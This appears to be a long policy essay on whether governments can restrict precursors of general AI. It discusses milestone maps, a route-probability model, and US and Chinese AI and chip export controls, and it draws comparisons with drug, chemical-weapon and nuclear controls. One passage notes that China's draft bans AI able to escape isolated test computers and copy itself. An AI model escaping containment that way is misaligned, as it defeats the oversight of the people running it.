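In their method, experts first list the milestones that AI would have to reach before some event, such as the arrival of human-level AI. They then draw a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would enable progress on the second. Finally, they look for milestones with many outgoing arrows and for bottlenecks on the way to an important later milestone. These are the canaries, and progress on one of them suggests that several other abilities may soon follow.

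Cremer and Whittlestone advise against asking machine-learning researchers directly for the milestones to human-level AI, because this is outside their expertise. It is better to ask them where their current methods fail, and to ask psychologists which human abilities machines lack. The organisers can then turn each of these shortcomings into a milestone.

To try out the method, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts from fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience. They drew the map of dependencies themselves, so it was an illustration and not a group forecast. It suggested three canaries:

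- representations that break a situation into separate elements which the system can recombine, as algebra does with variables
- flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it
- reasoning about things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention

On the map, the first of these underpins grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory. Flexible memory in turn makes it possible to keep learning and to revise interpretations when new information arrives.

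Such a map is hard to check. GPT-5's scores on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues show that by 2025, language models had abilities the map placed after the first canary, such as mathematical reasoning. The models may have developed the right representations during training, or they may never have needed them. Only a detailed study of the models' internal workings could show which, so a regulator watching from outside would not have known when the canary had appeared.

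The map was more accurate about memory, since GPT-5 still could not store new long-term memories. Continual learning, which the map showed as depending on flexible memory, was also a recognised weakness. But this accuracy would not have helped a regulator much, because a model could become excellent at mathematics and programming, and so at much of AI research, before it passed the memory milestone. A law triggered by that milestone would have taken effect too late to influence the first systems to automate AI research.

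Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledged that their map was far from definitive and that newly discovered connections could change which milestones were canaries. They preferred monitoring a few false canaries to missing a real one. That is a good policy for monitoring, where a mistake wastes some staff time, but a poor one for prohibitions. They also warned that a map of the most valuable milestones might speed up AI by showing researchers what to work on. A government could reduce this danger by keeping its map secret, but Cremer and Whittlestone wanted the canaries to prompt public debate about AI.

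### Asking the field

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a study of the field's future by 24 experienced researchers (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). The panel also surveyed the wider community, and 76% of the 475 respondents thought that adding more computing power and data to current AI models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to general AI (TechSpot). In written comments on AI agents, many respondents wanted more varied systems in which language models play a part but do not dominate (AAAI, 2025).

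A regulator who trusted this majority would have concluded that the main route to general AI was still undiscovered. But 67% of the respondents worked in academia and only 19% in companies, as van der Weij noted on LessWrong. Staff at the leading companies could see unpublished results that most academics could not, but they also had a commercial reason to be optimistic, so neither group was an ideal judge.

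Aguirre reached a very different conclusion in the same month, arguing that AI already had some ability in the areas where it still lagged, such as planning and continual learning, and that known techniques would probably improve all of them.

The evidence since then favours Aguirre on planning. The Decoder reported that the AAAI study listed long-term planning among the weaknesses of current systems, along with continual learning and episodic memory (memory of particular events). OpenAI's agents have since become able to finish many research tasks that take a person hours. METR's finding that progress has sped up also makes it harder to believe that the existing approach was close to its limits in 2025.

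The survey's question is still open, partly because it was about scale. Much of the progress since 2025 came from better algorithms and more reinforcement learning, and Kaplan's figures include record-setting models that used less computation than outsiders expected. A respondent who doubted scaling could say these methods were the new ideas the field needed. But OpenAI released o1 while the AAAI panel was still working, so training models to reason was arguably already a "current approach".

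This dispute matters because a law that restricts a line of research has to specify where the line ends. If language models and reasoning models belong to the same line, the field has followed one route since 2018, and a regulator could have restricted it. If they are separate lines, a new one became important within about six years of the first GPT, and a law written for language models might not have covered reasoning models.

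### Is there now only one known route?

In 2017 a regulator would have faced dozens of projects and no method that clearly worked. As of the end of 2026, training a large neural network to predict text and then improving it with reinforcement learning has worked far better than any other method. This history fits the case *Keep the Future Human* makes for capping computing power. If no other method works, regulators largely no longer have to choose among lines of research, because they can concentrate on a known method and the few companies able to use it at the largest scale.

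This argument is strong for the next few years, because a rival approach would have to overtake a method that is improving quickly and already attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. It is weaker over a longer period, because similar reasoning in early 2018 would have pointed to reinforcement learning on games. A restriction would also give many companies a reason to search for a different approach, which few have while the main one is legal and profitable.

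#### Alternative routes in China

China provides some of the best evidence that serious institutions still pursue other routes. In the 2020 survey, the only two projects based solely within a government were the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, both part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Brain-inspired AI borrows features of biological brains. One example is a network whose artificial neurons stay inactive most of the time, which could greatly reduce the energy and computation it needs.

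The computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that language models will lead to general AI. He wants systems that learn from little data and pursue their own goals, and in 2024 the institute presented a simulated child called Tong Tong. The Chinese government has also backed embodied AI, which learns by controlling a body such as a robot. The government's 2025 work report, its annual statement of priorities, lists this field among the industries of the future.

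These programmes show that the alternatives have money and capable researchers, but not that they will succeed. None has yet produced a system as general as the leading language models. Governments can fund one line of research for a decade without reaching general AI, as they did with the Human Brain Project, which cost about €600 million.

The alternatives to large language models also increasingly build on them. In 2025 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences built a brain-inspired model called SpikingBrain by adapting an existing language model. Many robots now run on networks trained first on text and images, then on movement. A restriction on training large language models would slow such alternatives too.

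A regulator has more reason to worry about an approach that needs neither language models nor many chips. Such approaches appear much further from success. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which could eventually help with brain emulation. The fly has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a person. But apparent distance is weak evidence when a single discovery can shorten it. Few people in 2017 would have guessed how close text prediction was to success.

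### A model of four routes

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the number of routes. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that four lines of research could each produce general AI within ten years, that each has a 30% chance, and that the success of one makes no difference to the chances of the others. All four fail with a probability of 0.7^4, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

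1 − 0.7^4 ≈ 76%

If a government blocks one route, three remain, and the overall chance falls to 66%. But the people who worked on the blocked route will look for other work. If they move to the other three routes and raise the chance of each to 40%, the overall chance becomes 78%, slightly higher than before the ban. This shift of effort from a restricted line of research to an unrestricted one is called substitution. In this example, the ban increases the overall chance if substitution raises the chance of each remaining route above about 38%.

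If all four routes needed a shared input, such as computing power, and limiting it halved the chance of each to 15%, the total would fall to 48%. The limit would work much better than the ban because it would leave no unrestricted route for people to move to.

The result changes greatly if one route is much more likely than the others. The second column of figures in the table gives that route a 70% chance and the other three 5% each, with almost the same starting total as the first.

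| Policy | Four equal routes (30% each) | One leading route (70%) and three minor ones (5% each) |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 76% | 74% |
| One route blocked, no substitution | 66% | 14% if it is the leading route, 73% if it is a minor one |
| One route blocked, with substitution | 78% (the others rise to 40%) | 39% (leading route blocked, the others rise to 15%) |
| Every route halved through a shared input | 48% | 40% |

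Blocking the leading route is very effective in this second case. Even if substitution triples the chances of the minor routes, the ban does about as well as a limit on the shared input. People who believe only one route is known to work are in effect saying the world resembles the second case, while those who emphasise past surprises think it is closer to the first.

#### What the result depends on

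The increase to 78% assumes that researchers are just as productive after they switch methods. The blocked route had a 30% chance, and the example adds ten percentage points to each of the other three. If specialists in one method are only half as useful in another, each remaining route might rise to only 35%. The total would then be 73%, and the ban would help a little. Some skills do seem to transfer well. In reinforcement learning, for example, DeepMind and OpenAI both moved from games to language.

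The assumption that the routes are independent is more doubtful. They share chips, researchers and ideas, and general AI may be easy or hard to build by any route. Suppose it is equally likely to be easy, giving each route a 50% chance of success, or hard, giving each a 10% chance. Each route's average chance is still 30%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 76% to 64%. Blocking one route lowers it to 57%, a smaller reduction than before, because the routes now tend to succeed together and any of the other three could replace the blocked one. Halving every route's chance instead lowers it to 43%.

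The advantage of limiting an input also depends on every route needing it. If one of the four equal routes did not need much computing power, a limit that halved the chances of the other three would leave a total of 57% instead of 48%. If developers then moved into the unaffected route and doubled its chance to 60%, the total would rise to 75%, almost where it started.

The model treats the routes to general AI as alternatives, but text prediction and reinforcement learning turned out to be parts of the same route. If general AI needs both, a regulator can stop it by blocking either one. A regulator who thinks a necessary component is just one of several alternatives will underestimate how much restricting it can achieve.

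Finally, because of its ten-year limit, the model does not capture the value of delay. It treats a policy that postpones general AI from the ninth year to the eleventh as a complete success and one that postpones it from the second year to the ninth as worthless, even though the second policy would give society much more time to prepare.

### Restricting, promoting and waiting

The evidence at the end of 2026 favours the case with one leading route, at least for the next few years. That supports restricting large language models and the computing power behind them, but gives little support to banning minor lines as a precaution. In the table, blocking a minor line lowers the chance of general AI by only one percentage point, while society loses whatever else that research would have produced. It makes more sense to monitor the minor lines and restrict them only if they start to catch up.

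Promoting a safer route also needs foresight. Suppose officials correctly identify one of the four equally likely routes as safer, and their funding raises its chance of success from 30% to 40%. The chance of general AI from any route then rises to 79%. If the funding also draws researchers away from the other three routes and lowers each one's chance to 25%, the overall chance is 75%, and the chance that at least one of the riskier routes succeeds falls from 66% to 58%. The grants reduce danger mainly by drawing people away from riskier work, so a programme that only adds new researchers may not help.

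If the officials choose wrongly, they increase the chance that a dangerous route succeeds. This is harder to undo than a mistaken ban, because people will still know what the research found after the government stops funding it. Officials who are unsure which route is safer should therefore prefer safety methods that would work with several kinds of AI, which is another reason to fund tests for hidden goals.

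Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. A regulator who did nothing between 2017 and 2020 would have seen GPT-3 appear. In the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, specialists could see that text prediction was promising, and the industry was still small compared with what it became. A regulator acting in 2020 would therefore have lost little by waiting and could have chosen a much better target. By 2023, regulation would have had to deal with a product that had an enormous audience and powerful investors, which is the difficulty Collingridge described.

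The table gives a rough idea of what such knowledge is worth. Suppose one of the four routes is leading, but the regulator does not know which. Blocking one at random leaves, on average, a 58% chance of general AI. If waiting lets the regulator identify the leading route with 80% accuracy, the average falls to 26%, ignoring substitution. Waiting would then be worthwhile unless general AI has more than about a 44% chance of arriving in the meantime.

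That calculation assumes that the regulator will notice the answer when it appears and can act on it quickly. Baum's experience with public sources suggests that a government would need access to unpublished projects, for example by requiring developers to report large experiments. Legislators could also grant powers in advance that take effect only when evidence meets a stated test. Both measures matter more now that AI does part of the research, because developers might turn the next surprising result into a leading system in months instead of years.

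The case for waiting is also weaker than it was in 2017 because regulators now know which route is ahead. They would learn less by delaying a decision about large language models. They still know little about which alternatives could replace these models, so it makes sense to collect evidence about those alternatives before restricting research on them.

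## What happened when governments listed AI technologies for control

A government that wants to restrict or monitor particular lines of research has to list them. American and Chinese officials have both tried to list the important AI technologies for export control, which limits what companies may send or disclose to foreigners. Some of their lists are old enough to compare with what happened later.

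### The American list of 2018

The Export Control Reform Act became law in the United States in August 2018. Section 1758 required the Commerce Department and other agencies to identify the "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The department had to require licences for exporting them, at least to countries under an American embargo. Before choosing a technology, the agencies had to consider how far other countries had developed it, how controls would affect its development at home, and whether controls would limit its spread.

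Commerce published its candidates that November, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). They fell into 14 broad categories, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. The AI category named eleven branches:

- neural networks and deep learning
- evolutionary and genetic computation
- reinforcement learning
- computer vision
- expert systems
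- speech and audio processing
- natural language processing
- planning
- audio and video manipulation, such as deepfakes
- AI cloud technologies
- AI chips

This list did better than most forecasts of the time. Neural networks, reinforcement learning, language processing and chips all became essential to today's leading models. But the officials had named nearly the whole field, so they were almost certain to include the technologies that would matter. They even listed expert systems, which apply hand-written rules and which companies had been selling since the 1980s. Their examples don't suggest that they knew which branch was about to matter, although OpenAI had published its first GPT model five months earlier. Under neural networks they mentioned brain modelling, time series prediction and classification, and under language processing they mentioned machine translation.

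The categories also had little to do with general AI. They largely matched those in a 2018 report on China by the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, according to Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018). The officials had started from technologies they did not want China to acquire.

The notice gave the public 30 days to comment on how to define an emerging technology and which specific technologies within each category should be controlled. It imposed no new controls. Companies, universities and trade associations objected that the categories were far too broad, that much of the technology was already public or available from foreign suppliers, and that controls imposed by the United States alone would drive business and research abroad. A licence requirement for "neural networks", for example, would have covered spam filters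 and phone cameras, which Chinese engineers already knew how to build. The objections mattered legally because they corresponded to the three factors Congress had told the agencies to consider.

Commerce had also ruled out extending its controls to "fundamental research", which broadly means scientific work that researchers intend to publish. Google's paper on the transformer and OpenAI's on GPT would both have been exempt. Whatever the department eventually listed, researchers could still share the ideas behind the next generation of AI abroad by publishing them.

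### One control on imagery software

In January 2020 Commerce restricted a single kind of AI software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export it anywhere except Canada. The rule covered software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network well suited to images, to analyse satellite and aerial pictures. The software had to do all of the following:

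1. give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples
2. make the examples more uniform by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation
3. train the network on those examples
4. find further objects by matching their rotational pattern with that of the examples

The conditions spare ordinary software, such as a program that sorts holiday photographs, but each also gives an exporter a way to avoid the rule. A company could remove the graphical interface and have users type commands. It could also skip the adjustment for rotation and train the network on copies of each picture turned at many angles, a common technique that serves a similar purpose. The resulting program might find tanks just as well, yet fall outside the rule. The problem Hernández raises with capability bans, that an exact test is easy to evade, also applies to an exact description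 of a method.

The rule did show that an American agency can act quickly. It took effect on the day of publication because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from the usual notice and comment procedure. Commerce put the software in a temporary class, created in 2012, in which a control lapses after a year unless officials renew it or move the item to a permanent list. Officials extended this control to January 2022 (Thompson Hine, *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software*, 2021). A short expiry date fits Collingridge's preference for reversible decisions.

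Even this rule may not have come from the list of eleven branches. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) said the rule did not appear to be directly tied to the work on emerging technologies. If so, the AI list had produced no controls after more than a year.

### From methods to chips

In October 2022 Commerce restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, along with equipment for making them. The rule identified a chip by its processing speed and by how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as its existing A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, below the limit. A year later Commerce dropped the test of data exchange and relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

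TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each number processed

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The 2023 rule generally required a licence for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

This episode helps explain why hardware was easier to define. Different engineers can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet and get the same answer, but nobody can calculate a comparable number for reinforcement learning. When Nvidia found a gap in the definition, officials could close it by changing the formula, whereas closing the gaps in the imagery rule would have meant anticipating every other way to write the program. Chips also have to be physically shipped across borders.

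The controls have needed constant revision, however much they slowed China. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries without importing any. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to export chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each). Data centres must also investigate who owns their customers. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops, so officials still had to define a use of AI even though they had chosen to regulate hardware.

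### The weights of the largest models

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered model weights as well as chips. It would have required licences to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with an exemption for open-weight models. Weights are easier to define than a method because they are a particular file, which a developer can lock up. But they exist only after training, so controlling them cannot prevent anyone from building the model.

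The rule was never tested in practice. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) dates the rescission to that month, but the rule was not formally rescinded until the chip rule of November 2026, which noted that the earlier rule "has never been enforced". By then its threshold was outdated. According to figures that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published in December 2026, it would have missed most of the Claude models released that year.

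In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the restriction, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Naming a product is simple and leaves no doubt about what the control covers, but officials can do it only once the product exists.

### China's draft of October 2026

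Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China added personalised recommendation technology in 2020, after the first Trump administration had threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold. A program that chooses the next video is narrow AI, and China listed the technology because doing so gave it a say in the sale.

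On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's technology export catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The table lists the main items and also draws on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

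| Technology | Proposal | What brings a system under control |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection | Ban | Set performance levels, and the ability to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| Models trained on "core data" | Ban | Use of data that China classes as most sensitive |
| High-performance agents for sensitive settings | Ban | Use in critical infrastructure, defence or core government |
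| Core technology of leading models, including weights, source code and training methods | Licence | At least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
| Models trained on "important data" | Licence | Use of such data, with exceptions for very small shares and lawfully public data |
| Other advanced agents | Licence | Depth of tasks, accuracy and success rate |
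| AI that finds security flaws | Licence | Set performance levels |
| AI chip designs and computing clusters | Licence | New chip architectures; technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

The ban on malicious-code technology comes closest to covering the precursors that worry supporters of an AGI ban. It applies to systems that can escape from isolated test computers and copy themselves, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Autonomous replication was also one of Hernández's examples. But the draft restricts only exports, so a Chinese company could still build such a system and use it in China.

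#### Three tests for a leading model

ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the draft's training compute threshold of 10^26 operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25. Four models meet the parameter test, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters with 95 billion in use at a time. By the usual formula, training it to 10^26 operations would take about 175 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Llama 3.1 used. Counting all the parameters therefore suits Chinese models better, though a company could avoid the test by designing a model with just under 2 trillion.

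Unlike a fixed threshold, the top-ten test adjusts as the field advances and never needs lowering. But the draft does not name a ranking body, and a model can qualify through overall performance, specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or how often customers use it. A cheap, popular and fairly weak model could therefore need a licence.

Colville could not tell, for example, whether DeepInfer would need a licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this software, which makes models run more efficiently, four days after the announcement. DeepInfer is not a model, but the draft covers methods of speeding up leading models, and one model that DeepInfer supports came first in a usage ranking.

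#### Exemptions

The commerce ministry described several exemptions in its answers to reporters, reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. A company that wanted to release restricted technology as open source would get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would let exports go ahead almost as soon as they are reported. The same treatment would apply to Chinese companies' own data centres abroad and to joint research that uses foreign resources. Foreigners could use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without a licence.

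An "automatic" licence may still take time to obtain. China has no established procedure for issuing them for technology, and Colville notes that those for imported goods usually take ten working days. Even so, the open-source exemption means that a company could release a leading model openly after a short wait, putting it beyond anyone's control. ChinaTalk points out that companies also have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final, since public technology is exempt. Proposing to control a precursor could therefore speed up its spread.

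#### Registration

The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately and applies until the revised catalogue comes into force. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. The ministry can specify further cases. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is listed, and the requirement also covers transfers already under way. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

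ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the catalogue was still a proposal in early December. The final version may well be narrower. In the previous revision, the ministry proposed seven additions in 2022 and adopted four in 2023, after cutting or narrowing several items in response to industry (段, 鲁 and colleagues, *因时而变*, 2024).

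#### Safety or leverage

The ministry says it aims to prevent misuse, keep AI under human control, and encourage open-source work and cooperation, and it denies targeting any country. The Indian Express opinion article *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that the draft is better suited to gaining leverage over other countries. It points out that chip designs and software for combining different makers' chips in one training run carry no risk of misuse, and that the same package includes solar technology.

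The ban on malicious code fits the safety aim well, but the treatment of leading models does not. Letting foreigners use a model online but not download it would make sense for safety, because the provider could monitor for abuse and cut off access. But the draft would also license open-source release almost automatically, and the provider can't do either once other people have the weights. Computing clusters and chip designs are precursors of general AI regardless of their risk of misuse, yet the draft leaves Chinese developers free to improve them.

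### How far export lists are a guide to precursors

The American and Chinese governments listed technologies to keep them from rivals or to gain influence over those rivals. Neither was trying to prevent general AI, a goal that would change which technologies belong on a list. Under section 1758, a method that foreign laboratories already know is a poor candidate, because an American control would achieve little. For a government worried about general AI, that foreign knowledge would be a reason to seek an international agreement on the method.

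Commercial interests also limit what can be learned from how little Commerce restricted after 2018. The department had to avoid harming American industry, so it may have chosen not to list some methods it could have defined. A government that feared extinction might accept much more harm to industry. The wording of the imagery rule is better evidence, since its gaps would exist whatever the drafters' aims. They were describing a narrow program with a known military use, which is much easier than describing a training method that might one day lead to general AI.

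China's registration rule may be the most useful model for regulating precursors. In 2018 the US Commerce Department asked the public which technologies mattered and received arguments from companies with an interest in the answer. China is instead collecting records of actual transfers before it settles its list. A government concerned about general AI would have to ask developers to register large training runs and research projects, because a company that trained a dangerous model at home and never sent it abroad would have no transfer to register.

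## How controls on precursors have worked for drugs, weapons and biology

Governments have controlled the precursors of drugs and weapons for decades, and people who want controls on AI often cite that experience. Drug controls are the easiest to judge, because officials collect figures on prices, purity and hospital admissions and can soon tell from them whether a control is working.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

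In the 1990s, illegal American laboratories made most methamphetamine, a synthetic stimulant, from ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold medicines. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two suppliers that may have provided more than half of the precursors these laboratories used. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, used the sudden shortage to measure how losing much of a precursor's supply affects a drug market.

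They tracked methamphetamine in California before and after the closures, along with other drugs in case policing or drug use in general had changed at the same time. Hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so the shortage very probably caused what they saw.

| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | From about $30 to $100 a gram | Back to its original level within four months |
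| Purity | From 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Down 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Down 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

The price alone understates the shortage, because the drug was also less pure. If the highest price coincided with the lowest purity, the price of a pure gram rose from about $33 to about $500. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

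The effects of closing two companies were remarkable, even though they had mostly disappeared after 18 months. Delaying general AI by that long could be very valuable if safety researchers used the time well. But a drug control succeeds if it halves consumption, whereas a control on general AI can fail because of a single developer.

### How producers found replacements

The market recovered because producers found other ingredients and other places to work. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes a series of federal laws that each left some products unregulated, and producers switched to those products each time. A 1988 law covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine as bulk powder but not as tablets. A 1993 law restricted ephedrine tablets. In 1996 Congress tightened the rules on larger sales of medicines containing either chemical but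 exempted blister packs, and it kept that exemption when it lowered the sales limit in 2000.

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines used to make methamphetamine. Shops had to limit how much each customer could buy, and most had to check identification and keep the packets out of reach. Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare those that already had a law with those that did not. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%, but consumption and price did not measurably change. Users apparently bought methamphetamine from elsewhere, and imports from Mexico were rising at the time.

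Mexico then imposed its own controls and banned pseudoephedrine in 2008. Producers there switched to another starting chemical, P2P. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, by Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, examined whether the switch had brought weaker types of methamphetamine to the United States, since P2P does not normally yield the most potent form. Any such weakness did not last. *Methamphetamine supply in North America*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, puts average purity in the United States at about 95% between 2021 and 2024. Mexican laboratories had also learned to recycle their chemical waste.

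Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, presents the same problem. Midgette and Reuter (2024) list its many substitute precursors among the reasons synthetic drugs are harder to control than drugs made from plants.

#### When a control lasted

*Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?* (Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, 2025) reviewed 26 studies of 37 controls, most of them American. It classed 14 of the controls as effective and 23 as ineffective. The controls that failed did so mainly because officials had restricted chemicals that producers were not using, had concentrated on small producers, or had left suppliers free to find new sources and routes.

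The longest-lasting success involved cocaine. Producers purify it with potassium permanganate, which the United States began to control in 1989. Cocaine became scarcer, but only for a year or two. In the early 2000s, American production and exports of a direct substitute, sodium permanganate, rose sharply. When the government began to control sodium permanganate too in 2006, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. Researchers who followed the market for five to eight years saw little or no recovery.

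A regulator could conclude from this that a second control, on the substitute, may achieve more than the first. The evidence is limited, though, because two of the three studies of the 2006 rule came from the same team, and other changes in the cocaine trade may have contributed to the results. Giommoni and colleagues rated about a quarter of the studies they reviewed as at high risk of being confounded in this way.

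A control on a precursor can also change who makes the product. The Czech Republic restricted medicines containing pseudoephedrine in 2009, when most of its methamphetamine came from small home laboratories. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) found no improvement in arrests or poisonings, but growing involvement by organised crime. Small producers had depended on local pharmacies, while larger groups could import what they needed. A limit on AI chips could likewise remove small laboratories and leave AI development to a few organisations rich enough to get round the limit.

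### Chemical weapons and the general purpose criterion

Drug laws mostly list chemicals, so producers could escape them by changing ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a much broader ban with three lists, called schedules. The schedules determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may visit.

| Schedule | What it covers | Example | Main controls |
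|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons and close precursors with hardly any peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | Each country may hold no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | Precursors and toxic chemicals with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol | Countries declare plants that handle more than a set amount, and inspectors visit the larger ones |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in large quantities | Phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | Declarations and inspections at much higher amounts |

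Thiodiglycol shows why a precursor can be hard to classify. Manufacturers use it in ballpoint pen ink and textile dyeing, but it is also easily converted into mustard gas. During the 1980s the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of it. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians, and in 2005 a Dutch court convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes. A ban would have deprived the ink and textile industries of a useful chemical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them use it. Countries must declare plants that handle more than a tonne a year, and inspectors may visit those that handle more than ten.

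The ban does not depend on the schedules. Under a rule called the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities consistent with that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the schedules because cities need it to purify water, but a barrel of chlorine dropped from a helicopter is still a chemical weapon. The criterion also covers chemicals that the drafters had never heard of. Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules when Russian operatives used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but using them as weapons was already illegal. Member countries added Novichoks to Schedule 1 the following year.

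The words about types and quantities matter because nobody can inspect intentions directly. An ink maker that needs five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year but orders 500 would have to explain why.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped every government willing to lie. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals for destruction, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used chlorine and sarin after that. The convention's purpose test made the chlorine attacks illegal but no harder to carry out. Inspectors can use the convention's schedules of listed chemicals to find materials in advance, whereas the purpose test is mostly useful to a court after an attack.

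A law on general AI could borrow this structure. Legislators could ban any project that aims at superintelligence, whatever its methods, and keep a separate, changeable list of the chips, training runs and techniques that developers must declare. A project's size would be evidence of its aim, since a company building a scheduling tool for hospitals, for example, would not need 100,000 chips. But a test of purpose suits chemical weapons because the danger comes from people who mean to poison others. An AI company could pass such a test because it sincerely wants to build a helpful system, and still produce a dangerous one.

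### Nuclear material

Every nuclear arsenal depends on plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that weapons need, and plants have to separate it from chemically identical atoms that are only slightly heavier. Plutonium forms inside reactors, where it is mixed with intensely radioactive waste. Governments keep weapon designs secret, but the basic physics has been public for decades, so controls rely mainly on the difficulty of making these materials.

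The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures material in "significant quantities", roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb. One significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures set how large a loss inspectors must be able to detect. The time they have to detect it depends on the material, from about a month for separated plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. Hernández cites the figures as bright lines that AI law should imitate, but they do not allow a country to hide smaller amounts. Safeguards cover nearly all the nuclear material of a country that has renounced nuclear weapons from the start, so it may not hide even 7 kg of plutonium.

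Even these quantities depend partly on weapon design. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics of the 8 kg figure argue that a modern design could need much less. Better designs reduce the plutonium needed, much as algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed, but the reduction in plutonium has been far slower.

#### Why enrichment limits are so low

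Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and weapons use about 90%. The gap looks wide, but counting atoms shows that it is narrow. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235, and ignore losses:

| Enrichment | Total atoms left | Unwanted atoms removed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | 0 |
| 3.67% | 191 | 809 |
| 20% | 35 | 965 |
| 90% | 8 | 992 |

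Enriching uranium for a power station removes more than four-fifths of the unwanted uranium-238 atoms. A rule that applied only near 90% enrichment would leave inspectors almost no time to react, so negotiators set limits far below weapons grade.

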